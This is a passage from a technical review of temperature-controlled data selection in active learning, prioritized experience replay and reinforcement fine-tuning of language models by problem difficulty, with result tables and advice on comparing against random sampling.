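*Depth Uncertainty Networks for Active Learning* (Murray, Allingham and colleagues, 2021) varied the temperature during active learning, using softmax selection on BALD scores. It tested 14 regression datasets and the MNIST digits, usually labelling 10 or 20 examples per round, and averaged results over 40 runs. Its "temperature of 10" multiplies the score, so it is a coldness, equivalent to T = 0.1. This setting gave the lowest test loss on most datasets. The paper compared temperatures on the test data, so it may slightly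 overstate the advantage, and its plots show only averages, not the spread across seeds.

The best value can also differ greatly between datasets. Zhang, Sivanandan and Samaras (2026), in *ChanSFormer*, studied images with many channels, such as microscope images in which each channel shows a different fluorescent dye. Their program picks a random subset of an image's channels for each training step, favouring channels that are similar to one another. It samples channels instead of examples, but uses a temperature in the same way. The table gives the test score in percent, using all the channels of each dataset:

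| Dataset | T = 0.001 | T = 0.01 | T = 0.1 | T = 1 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAMMI (cells) | 67.3 | 68.8 | 68.4 | 66.3 | |
| So2Sat (satellite) | | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.0 | |
| JUMP-CP (cells) | | | 71.4 | 73.5 | 73.1 |

Tuning on validation data gave T = 0.01 for CHAMMI, 0.1 for So2Sat and 1 for JUMP-CP. These temperatures differ partly because the similarity scores vary more on some datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.13 to 0.17 on CHAMMI, 0.20 on So2Sat and 0.30 on JUMP-CP. Dividing each temperature by its dataset's standard deviation gives about 0.06, 0.5 and 3.4. The largest is still about 50 times the smallest, so standardising the scores wouldn't have made one temperature right for all three datasets.

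However, the curves are fairly flat near the best values. On So2Sat, the scores at all three temperatures were within 0.3 points of one another, about the standard deviation between runs. T = 1 would have been a good choice on two of the three datasets, but on CHAMMI it would have scored 2.6 points below the best temperature. This fits the finding of Kirsch and colleagues that results are often insensitive to T, though CHAMMI is an exception.

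### When a lower temperature was more stable

In *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the opposite effect in diffusion language models, which start from a fully hidden response and reveal its tokens (words or pieces of words) over many steps. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a maths or programming problem, and training makes the tokens of the successful ones more likely. Calculating this update exactly would take one pass through the network for each step, typically about 256 per response, so He, Chen and colleagues sample 16 steps.

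A step's score is the average of −log p over the tokens revealed in it, where p is the probability the model gave to each token. A high score means the model was unsure. The program draws the 16 steps without replacement, using a softmax over these scores with temperature T, so a low T favours the uncertain steps.

Lower temperatures gave more stable training and higher rewards, while the run at a high temperature collapsed after about 300 training steps. He and colleagues explain that a high temperature includes many steps whose tokens the model already predicts with great confidence. Repeatedly rewarding those tokens pushes their probabilities towards 1, and the model's responses lose the variety it needs to keep learning. The evidence is a single set of training curves, but the explanation is plausible because over 80% of the tokens had a probability of at least 0.9 when the model revealed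 them.

Several differences could explain why a low temperature helped here and hurt in the street-scene experiment:

- Every response contributes 16 steps at any temperature, so no problem disappears from training. Kim and colleagues' program could ignore whole images.
- The scores come from the response the model has just written. The program in the street-scene experiment used moving averages that could be out of date.
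- He and colleagues ignore every token to which the model gives a probability below 0.2, so the hardest tokens can't dominate. Without this rule, the average size of the gradient rose from 8 to 3,232. The generated street scenes often didn't match their labels exactly at the edges of objects, so the images with the highest loss probably included the worst labelled ones.
- In supervised learning, an easy example has a fixed label from outside the model, and seeing it again mainly protects against forgetting. In reinforcement learning, the target is the model's own output, and repeating it can make the model overconfident.

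Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it's unclear which matters most. But they suggest that a low T is fairly safe if the scores are fresh, the hardest cases are sound, and every part of the data is still sampled sometimes. Active learning with BALD scores meets some of these conditions, since each example enters the training set once and BALD discounts noise. That may be why T = 0.1 worked well for Murray and colleagues.

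He and colleagues also used a mild preference for uncertain steps. Their main experiments used T = 1, at which a step with a 30% token is only about three times as likely to be sampled as one with a 95% token. At T = 0.1, it would be about 100,000 times as likely.

### Changing the temperature during training

Loshchilov and Hutter ranked training examples by their latest known loss and made the selection probability fall exponentially with rank. They controlled this with the selection pressure s, the ratio between the highest and the lowest selection probability. In the terms used here, this is softmax selection on the negative rank with

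T = N / log s

On the 50,000 handwritten digits, a selection pressure of s = 100 corresponds to a T of about 10,900 ranks, and the hardest tenth of the data gets 37% of the draws. With s = 10⁸, T is about 2,700 ranks and the hardest tenth gets 84%. Raising s by a factor of a million therefore reduces T only by a factor of about four.

A constant s = 100 made training much faster than uniform selection. At s = 10⁸, the loss fell even faster in the first ten passes through the data, but then stopped falling and sometimes diverged. Recomputing every example's loss once every two passes drastically improved the runs at s = 10⁸ and changed little at s = 100. Stale losses were therefore a large part of the problem, and a strong preference was much more sensitive to them than a mild one. The recomputation added about 20% to the training time.

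Their other remedy was to lower s from 100 to 1 over 50 passes, which ends with uniform selection, but this was slower than a constant s = 100. The method made training about five times faster on these digits, but preliminary tests on the CIFAR-10 photographs showed no advantage over the usual practice of going through the shuffled data once per pass. These are 2015 results on small networks, and they may not hold for large ones.

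In reinforcement learning, Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, also used two controls. An agent learning to play Atari games stores its past moves and trains on them again later. The program scores each stored move by the size of its prediction error, p, and replays it with probability proportional to p^α, which is power selection with T = 1/α. They found that always replaying the move with the largest error had several problems:

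- The program updates an error only when it replays the move, so it may never return to a move that had a small error at first.
- Random rewards create large errors that don't reflect anything the agent can learn.
- Errors shrink slowly, so the agent trains on the same few moves repeatedly and overfits.

Their second control is an importance weight, (1/(N · P))^β, where P is the move's replay probability. This β plays the same role as the exponent λ for partial weighting and is different from the coldness. Leaving out the size of the gradient, a move's combined influence on training is proportional to p^(α(1 − β)). With the tuned values α = 0.6 and a β that rises from 0.4 to 1, this exponent falls from 0.36 to zero. So the program keeps choosing surprising moves, but by the end their influence is the same as under uniform replay. Schaul and colleagues argue that bias matters most near the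 end of training, since the data change constantly before then anyway.

They also had to cut the learning rate to a quarter, because moves with large errors produce large gradients. Anyone who lowers T should consider doing the same, or a poor result may come from overly large steps instead of the selected data. With these changes, the median score over 57 games rose from 111% to 128% of human performance. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same two exponents to language models and also raises β to 1.

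Recent schedules change T in opposite directions. *Online Data Selection for Instruction Tuning via Gaussian Processes* (2026), which chooses data for teaching a language model to follow instructions, starts with a low T to favour the most useful examples, then raises it to add variety and prevent overfitting. Keeping T fixed led to "significant training instability". Kim and colleagues go the other way, from random selection to loss-based selection. Their S-shaped schedule scored 48.58%, against 47.51% for random selection throughout and 47.15% for a linear change. A schedule that moves in the right direction at the wrong pace can therefore do worse than random selection, although with three runs, differences this small could be due to chance.

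*Active Learning Using Aggregated Acquisition Functions* (2026) describes a similar plan. It first uses only scores that favour exploring the data, then alternates between exploring and exploiting what the model has found, with longer and longer exploiting phases.

The disagreement probably arises because the scores become unreliable at different times. A model trained on a few dozen labels has poor uncertainty scores, so active learning should start with a high T and lower it as the scores improve. When the labels are already known, the program can measure the loss accurately from the start. The bigger danger comes later, from stale losses, overfitting and a final model that fits the wrong mix of data, so it makes more sense to start with a low T and raise it.

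Keeping T fixed does the opposite of what active learning seems to need, because the selection becomes more uniform as the scores shrink.

### Uniform shares and normalised scores

Another safeguard is to mix in some uniform selection:

q′(i) = ε/N + (1 − ε) · q(i)

The program picks an example uniformly at random with probability ε and uses the softmax otherwise, so the average wait for any example is at most N/ε draws. In the example pool at T = 0.05, setting ε = 0.2 cuts the wait for one easy example from 1.6 million draws to about 5,000, and the hard examples still get two-thirds of the draws. At the same KL divergence from the pool, mixing gives a slightly lower average score than raising T. But the KL divergence barely changes if the program stops picking a few examples entirely, and mixing prevents that.

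Adding a constant to every priority has the same effect. In *Actor Prioritized Experience Replay* (2022), the replay probability is proportional to p^α + μ, where p is again the size of the prediction error. This is the same as a uniform share of

ε = N · μ / (Σ p^α + N · μ)

The uniform share therefore grows by itself as the errors shrink, so a constant μ moves the selection towards uniform late in training.

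Normalising the scores keeps one extreme value from dominating the selection. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the units, but a single huge outlier inflates the standard deviation and shrinks the differences between the other scores. Schaul and colleagues limit errors to the range from −1 to 1. They had expected selection by rank to be more robust than selection by error size, but the two performed similarly, and they suspect this was because the limit had already removed the outliers.

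*Your Pretrained Model Tells the Difficulty Itself* (2025) also uses ranks. A language model scores the difficulty of its own training examples, and the ranks of these scores set the selection probabilities. One version favours easy examples and the other hard ones, but both select a mixture, because a strict order from easy to hard would lack variety.

### A procedure for choosing T

1. Rescore the pool just before selecting and divide the scores by their standard deviation. If there are large outliers, limit them or use ranks. If two random seeds rank the examples very differently, use a high T for now, because the model would mostly be selecting noise.

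2. Choose how much shift is acceptable, and let the program find the matching T. A reasonable starting point is an effective sample size of half the number of draws, or a KL divergence of about 0.5 nats if nobody plans to use importance weights. The program can try different values of T on the current scores until it hits the target, which takes no labels and no training. In the example pool, an effective sample size of 50% corresponds to T = 0.17. With 8,100 more easy examples, it corresponds to T = 0.10. In units of the standard deviation, these are 1.3 and 2.2, so standardising the scores does not replace this step. The program should repeat it in every round, and for large batches it should check the average shares of the whole batch as well as those of the first draw.

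3. Compare this T with half of it, twice it and uniform selection, using at least five seeds for each and the same seed sets. To avoid paying for separate labels at each temperature, rehearse on similar data that already have labels, hiding them until the program selects an example. If several temperatures do about equally well, take the highest. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, a T that was too low cost many times more than a good T gained. If no similar data exist, use the T from step 2 and mix in a uniform share of 10% or 20%.

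4. Watch for the warning signs below during the real run. The thresholds are rules of thumb, and no experiment has established them.

| Warning sign | When to worry | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Spread across seeds | The standard deviation is more than twice that of uniform selection | A larger random seed set, then a higher T |
| Loss on a fixed random sample | It rises twice in a row while the loss on the selected examples falls | Fresher scores, then a smaller learning rate |
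| Forgetting | Accuracy falls on random examples that the model used to get right | A larger uniform share |
| Collapse | The last N draws contain fewer than half as many different examples as uniform draws would | A higher T |
| Concentration on the extremes | The hardest tenth of the pool gets more than half of the draws | Reading those examples for wrong labels and noise |

With five seeds per setting, the standard deviation will double by chance about one time in ten, so a doubling calls for more runs before changing T. For the last sign, it helps to plot the shares of the hardest and easiest tenths over time, as in *ARIA* (2026), a paper on training image generators. *ARIA* measures difficulty for clusters of similar data, which also makes the scores less noisy because one odd example has little effect on its cluster's average.

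## Choosing problems by difficulty when language models learn by reinforcement

When a language model learns maths or programming by reinforcement, it attempts each problem several times. A program checks the attempts against a known answer, and training makes the successful ones more likely and the failed ones less likely. Computing time is scarce here, rather than labels. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection*, found that generating the attempts took about half the time of each training step. A program can save some of that time by using the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, to find and skip problems that would teach the model little.

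### What eight attempts can teach

A common reinforcement learning method for language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Each attempt at a problem gets a reward r of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its advantage A is r minus the average reward of all the attempts at that problem. The update is the sum of A · ∇log π over the attempts, where π is the probability the model gave to the attempt. The original version also divides A by the standard deviation of the rewards for that problem.

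If all the attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. For a pass rate p and eight independent attempts, the chance of this is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. The last column of the table gives p(1 − p), the variance of a single outcome, relative to its value at 50%:

| Pass rate | All 8 attempts agree | All 32 attempts agree | Relative variance |
|---|---|---|---|
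| 50% | 0.8% | practically never | 1 |
| 25% or 75% | 10% | 0.01% | 0.75 |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 3% | 0.36 |
| 2% or 98% | 85% | 52% | 0.08 |

A pass rate near one half plays the same role as a predicted probability near 0.5 in active learning, but it depends on the answer key. If the key is wrong, the pass rate is usually close to zero, so choosing problems with pass rates near one half will skip the problem. Choosing the hardest problems will collect it, just as selecting by loss collects mislabelled examples.

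### DOTS: predicting the pass rate

Measuring every pass rate would use up the computing time that selection is meant to save. Sun and colleagues' method, DOTS (difficulty-targeted online data selection), estimates them from a small sample:

1. The model attempts 256 randomly chosen problems, and the program records the failure rate on each.
2. A small trained network turns the text of every problem into a list of numbers, so that the program can measure how similar two problems are.
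3. The predicted failure rate of any other problem is a weighted average of the 256 measured rates, in which similar problems count most.
4. A final adjustment, based on the mean and spread of the measured rates, calibrates the predictions.

The predictions had an average correlation of 0.70 to 0.78 with the measured failure rates, compared with 0.07 to 0.27 when the similarity was computed from a language model's internal features without further training. Scoring 10,000 problems took 1.7 seconds.

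DOTS prefers predicted failure rates near 0.5. To justify this, Sun and colleagues prove that the expected squared length of the update from one problem is proportional to

p(1 − p) · (1 − 1/G)

where G is the number of attempts, so it peaks at a pass rate of 50%. The proof leaves out a correction for the relation between an attempt's reward and its gradient, because the correction was only about 8% of the main term when they measured it. But that relation is what the model learns from. If the rewards were coin flips that had nothing to do with the attempts, the main term would be exactly the same. The theorem therefore describes the size of the update, much of which is noise.

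The average update, where the noise cancels, is proportional to

∇p = p(1 − p) · (g₊ − g₋)

where g₊ and g₋ are the averages of ∇log π over the successful and the failed attempts. This also peaks at 50% if the difference g₊ − g₋ is equally large for every problem. It may be larger for hard problems, where a rare success could look very different from the usual failures, and the most useful pass rate would then be below 50%.

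DOTS selects problem i with probability proportional to exp(−|dᵢ − 0.5| / T), where dᵢ is the predicted failure rate. This is the softmax rule with the negative distance from 0.5 as the score. DOTS sets T = 0.001, so moving a prediction 0.01 further from 0.5 makes the problem about 22,000 times less likely to be drawn. This is close to top-K selection, though the prediction errors are much larger than 0.01 and add some randomness. The selection also corrects itself, because a problem's failure rate falls as the model practises it, and other problems are then selected instead.

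The experiments used Qwen2.5 models (open models from 2024) with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, trained for 60 steps in each of six combinations of model and dataset. DOTS reached the final accuracy of ordinary GRPO in 13% to 57% fewer steps and 23% to 62% less time. These runs also reused old attempts, which shortened each step by 11% to 13%. Without this reuse, the smallest model still learned faster with DOTS than with uniform selection. DOTS also beat a schedule that moved from easy to hard problems in three stages, based on difficulty ratings from another language model.

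### Choosing categories with a softmax

A simpler approach is to choose among categories of problems, such as difficulty levels, and then draw problems uniformly within each category. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning*, score each category by the average size of the advantages in it, ignoring their sign. With GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the expected size is

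2 · √(p(1 − p))

which is 1 at a pass rate of 50% and 0.6 at 10%. A moving average keeps the score up to date, and a softmax with temperature T turns the scores into selection probabilities. The method needs no extra attempts, because training already computes the advantages.

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *DUMP*, use nearly the same score but add a bonus for categories that have had few draws:

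√( 2 · log(n_total + 1) / (n_category + 1) )

After 100 batches of 128 problems, a category drawn 100 times has a bonus of about 0.43, while one drawn 1,067 times, its equal share, has a bonus of about 0.13. At DUMP's T of 0.1, the less-drawn category is then about 20 times as likely to be drawn, if their scores are otherwise equal.

In all three methods, a drop in pass rate from 50% to 10% lowers the score by 0.4, so their temperatures are easy to compare. Chen and colleagues used T = 1 for their 3-billion-parameter model, so a category at 50% is only 1.5 times as likely to be drawn as one at 10%. For the 7-billion model, they used values between 0.2 and 1, depending on the task, and at 0.2 the ratio is about 7. DUMP's ratio is about 55 before the bonus. In DOTS, a problem with a predicted pass rate of 10% has practically no chance of being drawn.

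Only Wang and colleagues tested what the temperature does, and they tried just two values, 0 and 0.1. They used logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The puzzles had 3 to 14 characters, with one category for each number. After 100 steps, always choosing the highest-scoring category (T = 0) gave an average reward of −0.91 on puzzles with 13 characters and −1.38 on those with 14, compared with −0.66 and −1.16 at T = 0.1. A right answer earns 2 and a wrong one −1.5, so if every answer was readable, the success rates were about 17% and 3% at T = 0 and 24% and 10% at T = 0.1. Wang and colleagues explain that the T = 0 version settles on one category early. It also fills each batch with a single kind of puzzle. The test shows that some randomness is better than none, but not which T above zero is best.

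On a mixture of 15 kinds of logic problem, DUMP improved results on nine, left two unchanged and made four worse. Wang and colleagues report an average reward of 0.90 without DUMP and 1.17 with it, but their 15 individual results with DUMP average 1.02.

The table shows Chen and colleagues' results on the hardest tests, as the percentage of correct answers. The first three are puzzles at a difficulty level absent from training, and the last is a mathematics competition for strong high-school students:

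| Test | 3B, random | 3B, softmax | 7B, random | 7B, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic) | 47.9 | 54.2 | 56.6 | 55.5 |
| Zebra (logic) | 28.5 | 34.5 | 32.1 | 35.5 |
| ARC-1D (pattern finding) | 31.3 | 38.1 | 43.6 | 41.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 13.8 | 17.5 |

The smaller model improved on all four benchmarks, and the larger one on two. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the smaller model's gain there is less than one problem. Chen and colleagues suggest that a stronger model can already handle harder problems and needs a curriculum less. In every run, softmax sampling moved from easier problems to harder ones without a preset schedule.

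Softmax selection showed its clearest advantage when the 3-billion-parameter model trained on all three puzzle types at once. It chose among nine categories, one for each combination of puzzle type and difficulty level, and accuracy on the hardest Countdown problems stayed stable. With random selection, that accuracy collapsed midway through training.

### How narrow the band should be

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ExGRPO*, looked at how strongly to prefer medium difficulty. Their method stores successful attempts and reuses them, so that half of each batch consists of problems the model has already solved at least once. It chooses these with a probability that follows a bell curve over the pass rate, with centre μ and width σ. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of a 7-billion-parameter model on six mathematics tests and three tests of other reasoning:

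| Selection of stored problems | Mathematics | Other reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No reuse (ordinary training) | 45.3 | 56.4 |
| μ = 0.5, σ = 1 (the default) | 48.4 | 58.3 |
| Wider, σ = 1.5 | 46.2 | 58.2 |
| Narrower, σ = 0.5 | 46.2 | 54.8 |
| Harder, μ = 0.25 | 46.3 | 58.2 |

The default did best, and the narrow band did worse than ordinary training on the tests outside mathematics. Zhan and colleagues conclude that a balanced preference for medium difficulty gives the most effective signal.

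However, if pass rates run from 0 to 1, a bell curve with σ = 1 is almost flat over that range. A problem with a 12.5% pass rate gets 93% of the weight of one at 50%, compared with 97% at σ = 1.5 and 75% at σ = 0.5. Differences this small shouldn't change accuracy by two points. Either the program used a different scale, such as successes out of eight, or much of the variation is chance. Between half and three-quarters of the default's lead over the other bands in mathematics came from AIME 2024.

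In their other experiment, a stronger test, they trained three models, each only on problems within one range of current pass rates, and a fourth on all the problems. The model trained only on problems with pass rates between 25% and 75% improved most. The models limited to easier or harder problems did substantially worse than the one trained on everything. Zhan and colleagues also found that the model tended to be less sure of its steps when it solved hard problems, which they link to poorer reasoning. A right answer to a hard problem may be luck, and rewarding it would then teach the model a bad method.

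### The case for hard problems

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, reached the opposite conclusion about difficulty. They wanted to know which tenth of a training set to keep when there is only enough money for a tenth. Before training, each model attempted every problem five times on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and ten times on a puzzle about tracking shuffled objects. They then kept the easiest tenth, the hardest, the tenth around the median pass rate, or a random tenth, and ran GRPO for 1,000 steps. These are the gains in accuracy on GSM8K, in percentage points:

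| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 |

Training on the hard problems gave the best results every time. The 30-point gap emphasised in the paper is between hard and easy problems, however. The advantage over a random tenth was only 1 to 5 points, except on the shuffled objects, where it was 4 to 15 points. A tenth of the 125 training problems there is just 12, so a lot depends on which 12 the random draw picked. Pikus and colleagues also report that Qwen3-4B improved on a much harder test, AIME 2025, only when it was trained on hard problems, but the gain was one question out of 15.

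Pikus and colleagues explain their result with the argument for DOTS, that training should use problems the model sometimes solves and sometimes doesn't. They find more of these among the problems that were hardest at the start. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the attempts had mixed outcomes in 34% of the training steps with hard problems, 25% with medium ones, 19% with random ones and 4% with easy ones. Across models and selection rules, the share of steps with mixed outcomes explained about two-thirds of the variation in gains.

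### The limits of raising difficulty

Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, tested whether it is enough to stay at medium difficulty. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with eight attempts per problem and three random seeds. In the "fixed-medium" runs, only problems with three to five successes out of eight contributed to the update. In the "staged" runs, the band moved in steps from five to seven successes down to one to three. It moved on whenever accuracy on 128 separate problems stopped improving. The model's accuracy before training was 61.4%:

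| Training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 64.4% ± 0.3 |
| Fixed medium (3–5 successes) | 64.5% ± 0.2 |
| Easy to hard, in an order fixed before training | 65.2% ± 0.2 |
| Staged, up to 2–4 successes | 65.9% ± 0.8 |
| Staged, after 100 more updates at 1–3 successes | 64.1% ± 0.5 |

Always selecting medium-difficulty problems gained nothing over ordinary training, while moving in stages to slightly harder problems gained 1.5 points, or about 19 of the 1,319 test problems. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the staged runs, because the first three rows give each run's best accuracy on the test set, whereas the staged checkpoint was chosen without looking at the test set. But the staged method also trained on fewer problems and differed from the others in several ways, so difficulty may not be the only cause of the gain.

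The evidence that the last step went too far is weaker. In all three runs, accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.2 points after the move to one to three successes. But one of the fixed-medium runs lost 2.4 points within 100 updates with no change in difficulty, so some of the fall may come from training past a good checkpoint.

### How far the settings explain the disagreement

The largest difference is when each study measured difficulty. Pikus and colleagues measured it once, before training. In a related experiment, their models had an initial pass rate below 25% on 34% to 41% of 1,000 GSM8K problems, so the hardest tenth probably consisted of problems that a model had failed five times out of five. A model with a 20% chance of solving a problem still fails it five times in a row about a third of the time. Since the models improved by more than 30 points, many of the problems classed as hard must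 have become medium during training. Li and colleagues measured difficulty throughout training, so their hardest band always held problems that the model was failing at that moment.

Li and colleagues also show that a fixed measurement of difficulty quickly goes out of date. They followed 1,495 problems through an ordinary run, with 32 attempts at each checkpoint. Of the 270 problems that began at medium difficulty, only 56 ended there. The order from easiest to hardest changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.81, which may be why an order fixed before training still worked well.

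The studies also define "medium" differently. Pikus and colleagues use the middle of the ranking, which need not be near a pass rate of 50%, while the other studies use a range around 50%. Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of the pass rate, so a problem with a true pass rate of 25% has about a one-in-three chance of getting three to five successes and counting as medium.

DOTS and the fixed-medium runs both aim at a 50% success rate, but only DOTS showed a gain. One reason may be that Sun and colleagues mainly measured how soon training reached a given accuracy, while Li and colleagues compared the best accuracy of each run, and a method can reach a given accuracy sooner without reaching a higher best accuracy. Li and colleagues' model also attempted each problem before the program selected or rejected it, so the selection saved no attempts.

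These differences explain much of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. Zhan and colleagues' model did badly when it trained only on currently hard problems. Those were competition-style mathematics problems, on which lucky answers may be more common than on grade-school ones. Li and colleagues got their best results from problems with a success rate a little below 50%. That would make sense if a model learns from a problem throughout its progress from failure to success, because a problem that starts at 30% has more of the informative range ahead of it than one that starts at 50%. No study has compared fixed and current measurements of difficulty, at several levels, on the same model and problems.

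### The objective that the selection changes

None of these selection methods corrects for the altered mix of problems. DOTS and ExGRPO use importance weights, but only to adjust for the difference between the current model and the older version that generated the attempts they reuse, so the overrepresented problems keep their extra influence.

The effect of this can be worked out in the same way as the equivalent loss. Suppose a problem's chance of selection is proportional to w(p), a function of its current pass rate. The average update is then proportional to the average of w(p) · ∇p over the problems, which is the gradient of the average of F(p), where F is the integral of w. Ordinary training has w = 1 and maximises the average pass rate. If w = p(1 − p), then

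F(p) = p²/2 − p³/3

and raising a pass rate from 45% to 55% counts about five times as much as raising one from 90% to 100%, or from zero to 10%.

DOTS uses a very low temperature, so F is close to a step at 50%, though prediction errors blur it. Training in effect maximises the number of problems that the model solves more often than not, much as uncertainty sampling between two classes approximately minimises the error rate. This goal makes sense if people will take the majority answer from many attempts, but less sense if they will use a single attempt.

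Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforce-Ada*, start from the objective instead. They propose to maximise the average of f(p) for a chosen function f, which gives each problem the weight f′(p). Their main choice is f(p) = log p, with the weight 1/p. Since a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, this maximises the chance of solving every problem in the set with one attempt at each. The table compares the weights that several rules give, relative to a problem at 50%:

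| Rule | Weight | 10% pass rate | 90% pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary objective | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Selection proportional to p(1 − p) | p(1 − p) | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| GRPO's division by the standard deviation | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| f(p) = √p | 1/(2√p) | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| f(p) = log p | 1/p | 5 | 0.6 |

The third row shows that the original GRPO favours very easy and very hard problems, unless all attempts at a problem get the same result. This partly offsets the preference for medium difficulty in Self-Evolving Curriculum and DUMP, which both keep the division that Sun and colleagues removed.

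Multiplying the update by the weight 1/p has no effect when all the attempts at a problem fail, because the update is then zero. At a pass rate of 10%, all eight attempts in a group fail 43% of the time (Xiong and colleagues give 19%, but 0.9⁸ is 0.43). Xiong and colleagues therefore generate more attempts at hard problems, in proportion to 1/p. One version keeps attempting a problem until it has K successes, which takes K/p attempts on average, so the proportion is right without an estimate of p. Another version estimates p from earlier attempts, generates attempts in proportion to 1/√p, and multiplies the update by the remaining 1/√p, so that the hardest problems don't take too much of the computing time.

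Many problems that look hopeless become useful with more attempts. On a sample of mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded on 26.5% of single attempts, but with 256 attempts each it solved 81.3% of the problems at least once. Xiong and colleagues report training up to twice as fast as with GRPO for the same total budget of attempts. The number of attempts per problem needs a cap, because the model might never succeed on a problem with a wrong answer key.

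## Testing whether selection beat random sampling

A finished active learning run doesn't show whether the selection helped, because nobody knows how the model would have done with the same number of randomly chosen labeled examples. *A Benchmark and Comparison of Active Learning for Logistic Regression* made this comparison on 44 real datasets. Uncertainty sampling did exceptionally well overall, but in many cases random sampling did nearly as well. Each project therefore needs its own comparison with random sampling.

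### A fair comparison

Both methods should spend the same budget, counting the seed set. If uncertain examples take annotators longer, hours are a fairer budget than labels.

Each run with uncertainty sampling should be paired with a random-sampling run that uses the same seed set and the same split into pool and test data. Suppose each method's accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points across runs, and the two methods' accuracies have a correlation of 0.8 within pairs. The difference in accuracy then has a standard deviation of 1.3 points with paired runs and 2.8 points with unpaired runs, so pairing gives the same precision with a fifth as many runs.

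Five pairs are enough to spot a very bad setting but too few to reach the usual 0.05 significance level in a two-sided exact permutation test. The test compares the observed difference with the differences obtained by swapping the labels "active" and "random" within each pair. Five pairs allow 2⁵ = 32 ways to assign the labels, so even if active learning wins every time, the p-value can't fall below 2/32, or 0.0625, as *Active Learning for Communication Structure Optimization in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out. With six pairs, it can reach 0.031.

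The test set should be a random sample of the data the model will be used on, drawn before the first round of selection. It also has to be large. If exactly one of two models is right on 10% of the examples, a test set of 1,000 gives their accuracy difference a standard error of one percentage point. Repeating the training doesn't reduce that error if every run uses the same test set.

Settings such as regularisation strength need retuning for each method at every budget, since a penalty that suits 20 labels may be too strong for 500. The tuning should use only the labels the method has collected so far, because a real project has no others.

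The comparison should also cover several labeling budgets. Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland (2024), in *Uncertainty Herding*, warn that methods designed for many labels can be much worse than random selection with few, and that the line between "few" and "many" differs between problems. Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, recommend averaging the score over the whole learning curve, which plots the score against the number of labels. Averages over only the early or late part ranked the methods differently.

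A study by Gonsior and colleagues explains why published comparisons disagree so often. It covered 4.6 million combinations of dataset, data split, seed set, batch size, model and selection method. When they ranked the methods using a small random subset of these combinations, the result often contradicted the full ranking. The rankings became reliably similar only from about 4,000 combinations. Results also depended on the software. Two libraries' versions of one method, QUIRE, produced results with a correlation of only 44.5%, and some versions of uncertainty sampling behaved more like other methods in the same library than like uncertainty sampling in a different library. A project should therefore run its random baseline through the same code as its active method.

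### Wrong labels on hard cases

Uy followed most of these rules in a test of whether annotators' mistakes cancel the benefit of uncertainty sampling. The model was a logistic regression, with its regularisation retuned at every budget. Each run started with 20 correct labels and added the five most uncertain examples, or five random ones, until it had 120. The score was balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on positive and on negative examples. These are the gains over random sampling with correct labels, averaged over the learning curve and 100 paired seeds:

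| Dataset | Examples | Features | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote Authentication | 1,372 | 4 | 1.45 (1.28 to 1.64) |
| Breast Cancer Wisconsin | 569 | 30 | 1.77 (1.47 to 2.11) |
| MAGIC Gamma Telescope | 19,020 | 10 | 1.09 (0.44 to 1.70) |

The gains were small but statistically significant on all three datasets, and they depended on the labeling budget. In a longer run on the breast cancer data, the advantage peaked at 2.47 points with 35 labels and fell to 0.27 points with 400.

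Uy then added wrong labels at nine rates from 0 to 30%, in two ways. Random noise flipped every label with the same probability. Difficulty-based noise flipped the same share on average but concentrated the errors on hard examples. Under this method, each example's chance of being mislabeled stayed below 45%. Uy used a separate random forest to identify the hard examples, so the noise didn't depend on the model being tested.

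On the breast cancer data, at six of the eight non-zero noise rates, difficulty-based noise reduced the advantage of uncertainty sampling by 0.84 to 1.26 points more than random noise did. The other two datasets showed no significant difference at any rate. Uncertainty sampling kept a positive average advantage on every dataset up to 30% noise.

The extra harm on the breast cancer data could have two causes. Uncertainty sampling may collect more wrong labels because it asks about the examples that annotators get wrong, or a wrong label near the boundary may do more damage than one elsewhere. To separate these, Uy reran uncertainty sampling with random noise, at a rate that produced the same average share of wrong labels by the end as difficulty-based noise had. If location mattered, the runs with difficulty-based noise should still have done worse.

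They did not do significantly worse on any dataset, and on MAGIC they did better, by 1.38 points at 10% noise and 1.89 points at 15%. This suggests that the number of wrong labels matters more than where they fall, though the control matched that number only on average and only at the final budget. The noise was also artificial, and real annotators may make mistakes in less regular ways. The useful figure for a project is the error rate among the selected examples, which a second annotator can estimate by relabelling some of them.

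### When the metric reverses the result

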